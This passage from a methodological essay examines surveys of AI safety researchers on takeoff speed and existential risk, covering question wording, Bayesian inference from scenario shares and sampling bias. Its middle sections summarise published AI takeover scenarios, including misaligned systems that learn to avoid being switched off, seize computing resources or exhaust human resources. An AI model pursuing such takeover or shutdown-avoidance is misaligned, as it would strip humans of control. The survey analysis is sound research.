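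The missing outcome also makes answers to the takeoff question hard to interpret, because two people with opposite expectations about AI could both answer 50%. The invented respondent gives a 50% chance that no four-year doubling will come first, but only a 20% chance of a one-year doubling. The remaining 30% could include an AI takeover so sudden that it never shows up in economic statistics, which is the most extreme kind of fast takeoff. It could also include a world in which nobody builds AGI and the economy grows at its usual rate.

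### Output and its growth rate

A more basic fault in the wording was that the poll asked about the doubling of "GDP growth", while Christiano's test is about the doubling of world output, or GDP. A commenter pointed out that growth doubles when it goes from 0.5% to 1% a year. The commenter also suspected that world GDP itself was most likely to double next after a severe war or depression, and suggested rewording the question to rule that out.

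Anyone who took "GDP growth" literally could get the answer wrong in either direction. In the first hypothetical world below, output grows by 3% a year until a mild recession, and a gradual AI boom follows the recovery. In the second, growth rises slowly for a few years before AI suddenly doubles output.

| Invented world | Growth in successive years | Literal question: does growth double over four years first? | Christiano's test: does output double over four years first? |
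|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, then gradual boom | 3%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 12%, 16%, 24%, 31%, 40%, 112% | No. Growth more than doubles in one year, from 1% to 3% | Yes. Output more than doubles in the years with growth of 12% to 31% |
| Slow acceleration, then a jump | 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5%, 4%, 100% | Yes. Growth doubles over four years, from 2% to 4% | No. Output rises by about 14% in those four years, then doubles in one |

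By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow in the first world and fast in the second. Under a literal reading of the question, the first counts as fast, because of an ordinary recovery unrelated to AI, and the second counts as slow. The two questions about catastrophe used the same phrase, so anyone who read it literally would have estimated the danger of AI after a change in the growth rate that may have had nothing to do with AI.

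Most participants probably understood what the organisers meant. The poll described the question as essentially Christiano's, and its example of a fast takeoff was a world that goes "from current growth rates to doubling within a year", which makes sense only for output. The organisers confirmed the mistake and added corrected questions, but left the originals in place because people had already answered them. The responses are therefore split between two versions, and early respondents who did not return to the poll answered only the faulty one.

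### Interviews and polls since then

Later projects have asked safety researchers about the future in other ways. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people about what human-level AI will look like, how it might go wrong and what the safety movement should do. Interviews avoid some of the problems of fixed wording, but their counts need careful reading. *Big Picture AI Safety* warns that people not counted as holding a view did not necessarily disagree with it, because not every topic came up in every interview. For example, if five of the 17 said that takeoff would be gradual and nobody said the opposite, the number who expected a gradual takeoff could be anywhere from five to 17.

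In June 2026, CaML, an alignment group, began a series of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked forum users how far they agreed with a set of statements. The users' comments discuss seven of these statements, which cover subjects such as training methods, the treatment of animals and the possible suffering of digital minds, but not takeoff speed.

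The closest is the statement that "multipolar worlds", in which several powers or AI systems compete, will lose more than 90% of the value they would otherwise have preserved. It concerns what happens if no single AI takes the lead, not how likely that is. Two people could both agree completely even if one gave a multipolar world a 5% chance and the other gave it 95%. One commenter assumed the world was heading toward a multipolar outcome. Another thought that even moderately reasonable competitors could avoid the loss by using AI to negotiate for them. The comments explain some users' reasoning but not the overall distribution of votes.

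For the second round, CaML first put its questions to a panel of 15 people it described as alignment researchers, including David Manheim, Jeff Sebo, Tobias Baumann and Scott Alexander. It planned to compare their answers with those of forum users in a later report. CaML's notes define terms related to topics such as safety benchmarks, role-playing by AI models and where to spend the next dollar. They don't define any terms related to takeoff speed or the number of leading AIs, which suggests that neither was a major subject. Participants were also meant to think about roughly the next two years unless a statement specified otherwise, and that limit would be awkward for a question about the whole of takeoff.

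A reader who wanted to take part in the second round found most of the statements too vague to answer. This reader's answers could have ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how terms were defined. The reader recommended making each statement precise enough for a public forecasting site to judge, and accepted that fewer people would then respond. To meet this standard, a takeoff question would have to refer explicitly to output and specify how to count futures in which neither doubling happens. It would also need a companion question about sudden jumps in capability, because someone with Gleave's views could expect extremely fast growth without such a jump.

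## Do the scenario answers show a shift towards gradual takeoff?

The field may have moved towards expecting gradual takeoff, but the scenario survey is only weak, indirect evidence of this. Most respondents had become less convinced of the "Superintelligence" scenario, which involves a fast takeoff, but they could have lowered their estimate of it without changing their minds about takeoff.

### The case for the inference

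In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year of work on AI safety or governance. If all 75 respondents answered, that is about 52 people, and chance alone is unlikely to produce such a large majority. For a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would be about 58% to 79%.

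The questionnaire's description of this scenario includes the word "quickly", and the other four descriptions include nothing similar. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander suggested two ways AI could improve quickly. AI systems slightly smarter than humans might speed up AI research, or a little more computing power might produce much more intelligence. For example, if $10,000 of computing power is enough for an AI with an IQ of 100, $50,000 might be enough for one with an IQ of 500.

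The averages also seem to support the inference. The two parts of "What failure looks like", which Christiano wrote with a gradual takeoff in mind, had a combined mean of 34%, about twice the 16% for "Superintelligence".

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had a history of overconfident predictions. He wrote that Yudkowsky's early arguments concentrated on a scenario to which most researchers now gave less weight than when they entered the field, which matches the survey's finding. He added that a sudden takeoff was arguably the central premise of those arguments, and that many people in the field no longer found the case for it compelling. Garfinkel supported the claim about takeoff with essays against fast takeoff, so he did not strictly infer it from the survey. But he introduced it with "for instance", so a reader could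 easily take the survey as evidence for both claims.

### Clarke and Martin's classification

The inference depends on which scenarios belong with which kind of takeoff. Clarke and Samuel Martin worked on this in 2021, when they compared seven prominent scenarios of AI takeover. They defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables were enough to tell the scenarios apart:

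- Speed is a matter of whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or improve step by step.
- The number of AIs is a matter of whether one system takes over or many do.
- Misalignment can be outer or inner. In outer misalignment, developers train a system on the wrong goal and it pursues that goal. In inner misalignment, the system picks up some other goal during training.

| Scenario | Takeoff | AIs that take over | Misalignment |
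|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box" (the survey's "Superintelligence") | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| "Flash economy" | Fast | Several | Outer |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| "Production Web" | Gradual | Many | Outer |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner |
| "Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage" | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

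Both parts of "What failure looks like" count as gradual, which supports the reading of the averages given above. They differ in the type of misalignment. The systems in part 1 pursue the goals people gave them, while those in part 2 learn something unrelated, such as avoiding being switched off. Clarke and Martin expected the point of no return to come sooner in part 2, because the AI systems only have to be able to stop people from taking back control and do not have to keep the world looking good to them.

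The last scenario in the table comes from Kokotajlo. Companies deploy many misaligned AI systems across the economy, and AI progresses much faster than today but without a jump. Each system has some reason to behave. Then one of them buys more computing hardware, spends more on improving itself, and gets further ahead until it can defeat all opposition. Clarke and Martin thought this would look a lot like the brain-in-a-box scenario, except that the world would already have changed a great deal.

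How likely this is depends on how much advantage a lead gives. If AI research speeds up so much that a year's lead is like a century's lead today, one project might well win. But if the whole economy speeds up equally, including the spread of new ideas to competitors, a year's lead would be as hard to gain as a century's lead is now.

A respondent who expected Kokotajlo's scenario could reasonably have put it under "Superintelligence", since it ends with one hostile AI in control and its final stage may be quick. Their answer would then raise the average for the fast scenario even though they believed in gradual takeoff.

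Conversely, a fast takeoff can fall outside "Superintelligence", as in "Flash economy", a scenario Andrew Critch described. After a breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent within months, which is slow enough for the others to copy the leader. They agree to divide up the Earth and the space above it, and each runs an industry to maximise production and exchange. At first people enjoy free housing and food, but by the second year they can no longer resist, and eventually the machines use up the resources humans need to survive. The scenario does not fit "Superintelligence" because several systems win. A respondent might have put it under part 1 of "What failure looks like", since production is an easily measured goal, or under "other scenarios".

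Nobody knows how often respondents classified a scenario in either of these ways. They answered in August 2020, before Clarke and Martin published their scheme, and the questionnaire described Christiano's scenarios without mentioning the pace of AI progress.

### From scenario shares to takeoff beliefs

Suppose every "Superintelligence" catastrophe follows a fast takeoff and every "What failure looks like" catastrophe follows a gradual one. The 16% and 34% would still be shares of catastrophes, not probabilities of each kind of takeoff. By Bayes' rule, the share for fast takeoff depends on both how likely respondents consider it and how dangerous they consider it relative to gradual takeoff. The share could be small because they consider fast takeoff unlikely, or because they consider it no more dangerous than gradual takeoff.

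Let r be the danger ratio: the probability of one of these catastrophes given a fast takeoff, divided by the probability given a gradual one. Then

odds of fast takeoff = (16/34) / r ≈ 0.47 / r.

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. If the two kinds of takeoff are equally dangerous, r is 1 and the probability of fast takeoff is 0.47/1.47, or about 32%. The probability falls to about 14% if fast takeoff is three times as dangerous, and to about 4% if it is ten times as dangerous.

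An example with 1,000 imaginary futures shows why. Takeoff is fast in 136 of them and gradual in 864. Catastrophe follows 30% of the fast takeoffs and 10% of the gradual ones, so r is 3. That gives about 41 catastrophes after a fast takeoff and 86 after a gradual one, the same ratio as 16 to 34.

The calculation assumes that takeoff happens and is either fast or gradual. The danger ratio covers only the three scenarios about misaligned AI, so it leaves out war, misuse and everything under "other scenarios". The calculation also assumes that respondents sorted their expectations the way Clarke and Martin later did. The next table relaxes this last assumption by moving a quarter of the probability for one kind of scenario to the other kind of takeoff.

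| Danger ratio r | Probability of fast takeoff, original sorting | If a quarter of "Superintelligence" belongs to gradual takeoff | If a quarter of "What failure looks like" belongs to fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 24% | 49% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 24% |
| 10 | 4% | 3% | 9% |

The implied probabilities of fast takeoff run from 3% to 49%, so gradual takeoff is more likely in every case. With the original sorting, this would change only if gradual takeoff were more than about twice as dangerous as fast takeoff. The more dangerous fast takeoff is assumed to be relative to gradual takeoff, the less likely it looks. Under these assumptions, the averages do favour gradual takeoff, but by anything from a slight to an overwhelming margin.

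The table also treats 75 people as one average respondent, although they disagreed a great deal. Suppose two respondents both have a danger ratio of 3. One gives "Superintelligence" 32% and the two parts of "What failure looks like" a combined 8%, while the other gives them 0% and 60%. Their means are 16% and 34%, as in the survey. The first respondent's answers imply a 57% chance of fast takeoff and the second's imply 0%, so the average is about 29%, twice what the calculation gives for the combined figures. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to do the calculation separately for each person, using that person's own danger ratio.

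### How dangerous respondents may have thought fast takeoff was

The survey results do not include that ratio, but Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah discussed it in April 2020, four months before the survey. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, they agreed that gradual takeoff was more likely but disagreed about how much difference it would make.

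Shlegeris put the overall risk at 50% and the chance of a gradual takeoff at about 70%. He thought a fast takeoff would end badly unless researchers had found ways of aligning AI at very little extra cost, and he gave them a 30% chance of doing so. That suggests a risk of about 70% after a fast takeoff. Fast takeoff contributes 30% × 70% = 21 percentage points to the overall risk, so gradual takeoff must contribute the other 29. The risk after a gradual takeoff is 29/70, or about 41%, and the danger ratio (70% to 41%) is about 1.7. Shlegeris said that takeoff speed was not a very important crux for him, because he expected poor coordination to make gradual takeoff dangerous too.

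A scenario's share of the risk can also differ from the probability someone gives that scenario. In these figures, fast takeoff accounts for 21 of the 50 points of risk, or 42%, although Shlegeris gave it only a 30% chance of happening.

Shah's figures vary much more. In the podcast, he put the risk at 5% after a gradual takeoff and said yes when the host asked whether it would rise to 10% after a fast one, which gives a danger ratio of 2. In the AI Impacts interview eight months earlier, he put the risk at about 70% after an extreme jump and 10% overall, which gives a ratio of at least 7. The two conversations differed in what counted as a fast takeoff and in how much safety work he assumed, but a respondent to the scenario survey could have had either set of assumptions in mind.

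The difference matters even for someone who strongly expects gradual takeoff. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that he would give gradual takeoff a 95% chance if human-level AI arrived in the next couple of decades. The remaining 5% would account for about 10% of catastrophes with a danger ratio of 2, and about 27% with a ratio of 7. So a researcher could be 95% confident of gradual takeoff and still give "Superintelligence" a higher share than the survey's average of 16%.

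The arguments do not settle what the ratio should be. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that gradual takeoff is probably safer on the whole, but not clearly so. It would give people a chance to learn from weaker systems and governments more time to take control of a reckless project. But years of harmless progress might persuade everyone that the warnings were alarmist, and by then society might depend too much on AI to stop using it. Small risks also accumulate, so twenty steps with a 2% chance of disaster each carry a combined risk of about 33%.

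A fast takeoff might also get more careful scrutiny if people could see the threshold coming. The same post points out that before setting off a nuclear explosion, physicists investigated whether it would ignite the atmosphere, and that scientists assessed the danger of experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN. A gradual danger may have no obvious moment for such a check. Clarke and Martin made the related point that if quick fixes can't solve the alignment problem, they postpone the disaster until the systems are more powerful. For someone who finds these arguments convincing, r may be close to 1 or even below it.

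### A falling share with the same belief in fast takeoff

The averages above are all from August 2020, so they can't show a shift. They would be the same whether researchers had always given fast takeoff a 14% chance or had recently come down from 80%. Only the 69% finding is about change, and the gap between scenarios and takeoff affects it too.

Suppose a respondent entered the field after reading Bostrom. She gives fast takeoff a 20% chance and thinks half of fast takeoffs would end in the "Superintelligence" scenario, so she puts the risk from that scenario at 10% and the risk from everything else at only 2%. Later she reads Christiano on gradual failures and Dafoe on war, and raises her estimate for everything else to 20%.

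| | First year in the field | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of fast takeoff | 20% | 20% |
| Risk from "Superintelligence" | 10% | 10% |
| Risk from all other scenarios | 2% | 20% |
| Total risk from AI | 12% | 30% |
| Conditional probability of "Superintelligence" | 10/12 ≈ 83% | 10/30 ≈ 33% |

Her conditional probability has fallen by 50 points, although her view of takeoff has not changed. She is also much more worried about AI than before. If she compared her conditional probabilities, she would be among the 69%.

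Carlier and colleagues warned in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that respondents might have lowered their estimates because they now thought other scenarios were more likely to happen first, and "not necessarily because" they thought fast takeoff or the scenario's other premises had become less plausible.

The words "happening first" suggest that an estimate could also fall because another catastrophe seemed more likely to come before the scenario. The published finding doesn't specify whether respondents compared conditional probabilities or the plain probability that the scenario would ever occur. If they compared plain probabilities, the respondent in the table would have reported no change, since hers stayed at 10%. But suppose she now also believes there is a 20% chance that a war or some other AI catastrophe will end civilisation before anyone can build a superintelligent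 system. Her estimate for "Superintelligence" then drops from 10% to 8%, because it can only happen in the remaining 80% of cases. Her view of how a takeoff would go if civilisation lasted long enough has not changed.

Respondents could also have come to doubt a different premise, since the scenario requires a rapid rise, a single winner and hostile goals, and doubts about any of these lower its probability. For example, someone might think that fast takeoff has a 40% chance, that a single system would then win 75% of the time, and that a winning system would be hostile 50% of the time. That person would give the scenario a 15% chance. If they lowered only the last figure, to 30%, the scenario's probability would fall to 9%.

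Researchers had reasons for doubts of this kind that had nothing to do with the speed of takeoff. In his interview with AI Impacts, Shah questioned the traditional picture of an AI as a fixed objective attached to a general-purpose intelligence. He thought systems trained by current methods were more like a mixture of rules of thumb, which made him less confident in the original arguments. He also expected more capable AI to become easier to understand, because it would use concepts similar to human ones. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* mentions criticism of another argument once used to support the case for AI risk, which used a mathematical theory of rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. Garfinkel knew at least one prominent researcher whom the criticism had convinced.

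Even researchers who changed their minds about how AI would develop may not have changed their minds about how fast. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's typical scenario in 2008 was a small team with little computing power discovering a few deep insights in its basement. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of data and computing power. A researcher might have rejected that scenario for this reason and still believe that a large laboratory could make a sudden leap.

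Some researchers did change their minds about takeoff itself. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that two essays published in February 2018 made him think continuous takeoff was more likely, and Shlegeris recalled that at 18 he had pictured people solving the problem in their lab while the rest of the world ignored them. If either answered the survey, a lower estimate from him for "Superintelligence" might well reflect his new view of takeoff. The survey can't show how many of the 69% were like them and how many were like the respondent in the table.

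### Memory and starting estimates

The 69% also depends on people's memories of what they used to think, because the team surveyed everyone only once. Some respondents had to recall an opinion from many years earlier, which they may never have put a number on. A person who now regards the classic scenario as old-fashioned may exaggerate how firmly they once believed in it.

Even recent estimates can be hard to remember. In a later online discussion, Shah said that, if he recalled correctly, he had put the chance of doom after a fast takeoff at about 80% in the podcast with Shlegeris. But when the host asked him about that risk on the podcast, he agreed to 10%. Either he misremembered, or he gave two very different figures in one conversation. A survey respondent who misremembered an earlier estimate could easily report a decline that never happened or miss a real one.

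The published results include no matching question about the gradual scenarios. If respondents had also lowered their estimates of both parts of "What failure looks like", the 69% might only mean that people become less worried about every specific scenario as they learn more. If they had raised those estimates, a shift towards gradual takeoff would be easier to believe. Many respondents couldn't have made the comparison, because they entered the field before Christiano published these scenarios in 2019. When they started, "Superintelligence" had few well-known alternatives. As the list of scenarios grew, its conditional probability had to fall unless all the probability assigned to the new ones came from the old "other" category.

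A breakdown by year of entry would help test this explanation. If new scenarios caused most of the decline, people who joined in 2014 should report a decline far more often than people who joined in 2019. The abridged results don't include this breakdown or show how much the estimates changed. If 69 out of 100 people lowered their estimate by two points and 20 raised it by ten, the average would go up slightly.

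High starting estimates also have more room to fall than to rise, since an estimate of 80% can drop by 80 points but rise by only 20. People who choose a career in AI safety probably start with unusually high estimates, because the classic scenario drew many of them to the field. A simple model shows how this could produce a majority like the survey's without a general change of opinion.

Suppose each person's estimate of "Superintelligence" varies randomly over the years between 10%, 30% and 50%, each equally likely, and people join the field only when their estimate is 30% or 50%. Years later, those who joined at 50% have a two in three chance of a lower estimate and no chance of a higher one. Those who joined at 30% have a one in three chance of each. If the two groups are equally large, half of all researchers will have lowered their estimate and one sixth will have raised it, even though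 opinion in the general population hasn't changed. If people join only at 50%, two thirds will have lowered it, which is close to the survey's 69%. Real opinions are not random, so the model can't explain the whole 69%, but some of the decline would probably have appeared in any field that recruits people when they are most worried.

### The use of the 69%

Most respondents to the survey believed they gave "Superintelligence" less weight in August 2020 than in their first year in the field. This would be hard to reconcile with a general move towards the classic scenario, since people who had become more convinced that one AI would suddenly take over should mostly have raised their estimates. It fits Alexander's conclusion in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that concerns had "diversified a lot", but that conclusion is about the range of dangers people took seriously, not about takeoff.

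This majority is weak evidence of a shift towards gradual takeoff. If researchers had shifted, a majority like this would be very likely, perhaps 90%. If they had not, it would still be fairly likely for the reasons above, and 60% seems a reasonable guess. Someone who began with even odds that the shift had happened would then move from 50% to 90/(90 + 60), or 60%. A reader who thinks the other explanations are less important would give such a majority a lower chance of occurring without a shift, and so would move further, but the finding would be proof only if that chance were close to zero.

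To measure a shift, researchers would have to ask about takeoff separately from the catastrophe that follows it. A reader who commented on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was already trying something similar, with a survey that would break scenarios into components, including takeoff speed and the type of AI, and collect a likelihood for each. A method would then combine the components into complete scenarios, using the likelihoods to narrow down what could otherwise be tens of millions of them. Researchers would also have to survey the same people again some years later to see whether they had changed their minds.

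## Whose views do the answers represent?

The two surveys of safety researchers directly describe only the people who answered them, 75 in one and 44 in the other. Their results represent a wider group only if the people invited were typical of that group and those who replied were typical of those invited. Neither survey used a random sample, so both conditions are open to doubt.

### The invitation lists

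Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wanted to survey "prominent" safety and governance researchers, while Bensinger wanted to survey people "working on long-term AI risk". The table shows whom they invited.

| Group | Scenario survey | Bensinger survey |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Center for Human-Compatible AI, MIRI, Open Philanthropy | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, DeepMind | Not listed | Yes |
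| People who had recently left OpenAI | Not listed | Yes |
| AI Impacts, Center on Long-Term Risk, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Future of Life Institute, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Mila, Partnership on AI | Yes | No |
| Independent researchers | Yes | No |

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* is therefore the better guide to the views of people who study AI policy, or who study AI as one of several threats to humanity. It may reveal little about what people thought inside the companies that were building the most capable systems. It introduces its list of organisations with "including", so the list may be incomplete and some staff at OpenAI or DeepMind may have been invited, but the published results don't show whether any took part.

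No respondent to the Bensinger survey listed DeepMind as their affiliation either, but 17 of the 44 did not give one, so up to 17 respondents could have been from DeepMind.

Bensinger also had little control over who saw his survey, because his contacts decided which of their colleagues counted as working on long-term AI topics. According to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, the contact at the Future of Humanity Institute preferred to include too many people rather than too few, and thought five to eight of them might not belong. At least two of the 44 respondents were general staff at the institute.

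Beth Barnes of OpenAI posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and told people to reply only if they fitted the description. If she guessed that 20 people did and the true number was 40, the total of 117 would rise to 137 and the response rate would be 32%, not 38%. Leaving out the doubtful people at the Future of Humanity Institute would raise the rate to about 40%. These errors are fairly small. A bigger problem is that people in the channel had to decide for themselves whether they worked on long-term AI risk, and someone who thought the subject was overblown may have been less likely to say yes.

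Bensinger checked whether people who received the survey late had replied less often. Counting only respondents who named an affiliation, the response rate was about 30% for people who received it on 3 or 4 May, 29% for 10 May and 28% for 15 to 17 May, so a shortage of time doesn't seem to have kept many people from replying. These rates must leave out at least 20 of the 117 people who received the survey, possibly including the whole DeepMind group, because the 27 respondents who named an affiliation are only 23% of 117.

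### The people who did not reply

The 69% who had lowered their estimate of "Superintelligence" amount to about 52 people if all 75 respondents answered the question. The other 60 people on the list could have answered in any way, so the share among all 135 lies between

52/135 ≈ 38.5% and (52 + 60)/135 ≈ 83%.

The next table shows some possibilities in between.

| Share of the 60 non-respondents who had lowered their estimate | Share of all 135 |
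|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 69%, the same as respondents | 69% |
| All | 83% |

For a majority of the whole list to have lowered their estimate, only 16 of the 60 non-respondents (27%) need to have done so. That is less likely if many non-respondents still believed in the classic scenario, and there is some reason to think they did. Only one respondent named MIRI, whose researchers had a reputation for expecting a fast takeoff, although Bensinger contacted 17 people there nine months later. If 15 of the 60 were at MIRI and none of them had lowered their estimate, 16 of the other 45 (36%) would need to have done so, which is still only about half the rate among respondents.

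The abridged results don't include the number of people who answered this question, and some may have skipped it. Anyone in their first year in the field had no earlier year to compare with. If only 55 people answered, 38 of them would be 69%, and the range for the whole list would widen to between 28% and 87%.

Bensinger's results are more vulnerable to non-response bias because only 44 of the 117 people he contacted replied. Since the 73 who did not reply are a majority, the median for the whole group could be any value. On the misalignment question, the mean among respondents was 40%, but the mean for the whole group could be anywhere from about 15%, if every non-respondent had answered 0%, to about 77%, if every one had answered 100%.

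Nobody expects non-respondents to be that extreme. But if the 73 people who didn't answer Bensinger's survey had a mean of about 13%, the mean for all 117 would be 23%, the same as the scenario survey's mean for total risk. Non-response could plausibly explain the entire gap between the surveys, but nobody has followed up with the non-respondents to check.

### The usual margin of error

For a random sample of 75 people, the margin of error on 69% is

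1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 75) ≈ 10.5 percentage points.

The formula behind the earlier interval of 58% to 79% assumes that the 75 people were a random draw from a very large population. If the population is the 135 people on the list, the sample includes more than half of it, and the standard correction for this reduces the margin to about 7 points. A reader who applied the correction would put the true share between 62% and 76% and feel more confident than before.

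Both intervals account only for random sampling error, but the respondents were not a random sample. The team chose whom to invite, and the invitees chose whether to answer. The range of 38.5% to 83%, which requires no assumption about why some invitees didn't answer, is about three times as wide as the corrected interval. Even that range is too narrow for the field as a whole, because it leaves out everyone who wasn't invited.

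A larger sample would reduce random error but would not necessarily make the answers more representative. If worried people are twice as likely to answer, they will be over-represented among 7,500 respondents just as they are among 75. The confidence intervals are still useful for checking whether chance alone could have produced a result, but the field's actual views could fall outside them.

### People who choose to work on AI safety

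Even if a survey reached every AI safety researcher and all of them replied, it would still represent the views of people who chose to work on AI safety, often because they were already worried about the danger.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with suitable skills, 1,000 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% and 9,000 put it at 2%, so the mean estimate is 4.8%. If one in 20 of the worried people goes into AI safety, compared with one in 300 of the others, the field has 50 worried members and 30 unworried ones. Their mean estimate is 19.5%, about four times that of the original group, though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. A survey of the field would also miss people who looked into the subject, decided the risk was small and went to work on something else.

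*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how large such effects can be. In a poll taken before an event at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. People who attend an event about a danger are likely to be worried about it already. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers altered the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had advanced a good deal in the more than two years between the surveys.

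The medians of 10% and 30% don't show what a neutral person would conclude after studying the arguments, because few neutral people were in a position to answer. This selection effect doesn't mean the safety researchers were wrong. They had spent far more time on the question than most people, and many fields attract people who think the subject is important. People who build AI for a living are also a selected group, because someone who thought the technology was likely to end in disaster might avoid that career.

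### Colleagues who influence one another

Safety researchers in 2020 read the same essays and often knew one another. The acknowledgements in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and in Bensinger's survey show how small the group was. Rohin Shah commented on the questions for both surveys and persuaded Bensinger to include Open Philanthropy and researchers who worked on strategy and forecasting. AI Impacts had interviewed Shah about his views in 2019, and the *Alignment Newsletter*, which he wrote for, summarised both surveys.

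A researcher who adopted a 10% estimate from Toby Ord still holds that estimate and should count as one person in a description of opinion. Shared sources become a problem when someone treats the number of respondents as a measure of how much evidence supports the average. If seventy-five people worked out their answers separately, their mistakes would tend to cancel out, whereas people who relied on the same essay would share any mistakes in it.

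Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent judgements. If n people give estimates, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, the 75 respondents to the scenario survey are worth 75/8.4, or about 9, independent people. Bensinger's 44 are worth about 8, so the larger survey has almost no advantage. A survey of 1,000 people would be worth just under 10, and no number of respondents could ever exceed 10, because every extra person brings the same shared error.

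Nobody has measured the correlation among safety researchers, and 0.1 is only an illustration. At 0.01, the 75 respondents would be equivalent to about 43 independent ones. Their answers to the question about total risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%, so they didn't all copy one authority. However, a wide spread can't rule out a shared error. If one bad argument had made everyone's estimate 10 points too high, the answers would be just as spread out.

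In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke suggests considering something like the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This would show how much researchers change their answers when they learn what their colleagues think, though it would not remove influences from before the first round.

### AI researchers at large

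Surveys of AI researchers in general avoid some of these problems, because most of the people they reach did not choose a career in response to AI risk. AI Impacts knew of six such surveys in May 2023. An early one, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, suggested that opinions depend on who is asked. Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that they surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% for those in ordinary technical research.

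AI Impacts ran its own surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third, in which 2,778 researchers gave predictions in October 2023. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents' median probability of human extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

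The 10% matches the scenario survey's median for total risk, but the two figures are more than four years apart and the questions differed. In the survey of researchers at large, 83% considered AI-assisted false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. These results are consistent with the 10% estimate, because a person can think catastrophe is that likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

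The main advantage of AI Impacts' surveys over the surveys of safety researchers is a clear rule for whom to invite, so nobody has to judge who is an expert or a "prominent" researcher. Such judgements can be wrong. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament invited Zach Stein-Perlman, then at AI Impacts, as an AI expert, but AI Impacts notes that he wasn't one. The rule probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws from.

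That gap has been hard to fill. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, one of whom put the chance of human extinction at about one half. But according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that the group includes too many safety team members to be representative.

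Non-response could also distort the AI Impacts surveys far more than the scenario survey. In the newest edition, 1,489 people answered a version of the extinction question, and 51% of them (about 760) put the chance at 10% or more. If everyone at the 19,874 addresses had answered, that share could have been anywhere from 4% to 96%. The survey has about twenty times as many respondents as the scenario survey, but its bounds are twice as wide because only a tenth of the invitees replied.

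The survey's defenders therefore have to show that opinions about risk had little to do with who replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025 and mostly about the 2023 edition, argues this in some detail. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents received $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit on seeing a question about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many of them can have been safety researchers.

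The strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about those effects. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People drawn to the survey by their fear of AI can't have produced that figure. It could still be too high if people who find the idea silly tend to ignore surveys about the future of AI, however much they have thought about it. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024, two of the twelve non-respondents who gave reasons mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems.

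Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the project, replied that there should be at least one survey of whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Van Erven's complaint doesn't apply to the scenario survey, which described five ways a catastrophe could happen, but its list included only people who already studied such scenarios.

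### Familiarity and concern

If safety researchers are more worried than other AI researchers, one reason might be that they know more about AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a link between knowledge and concern. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

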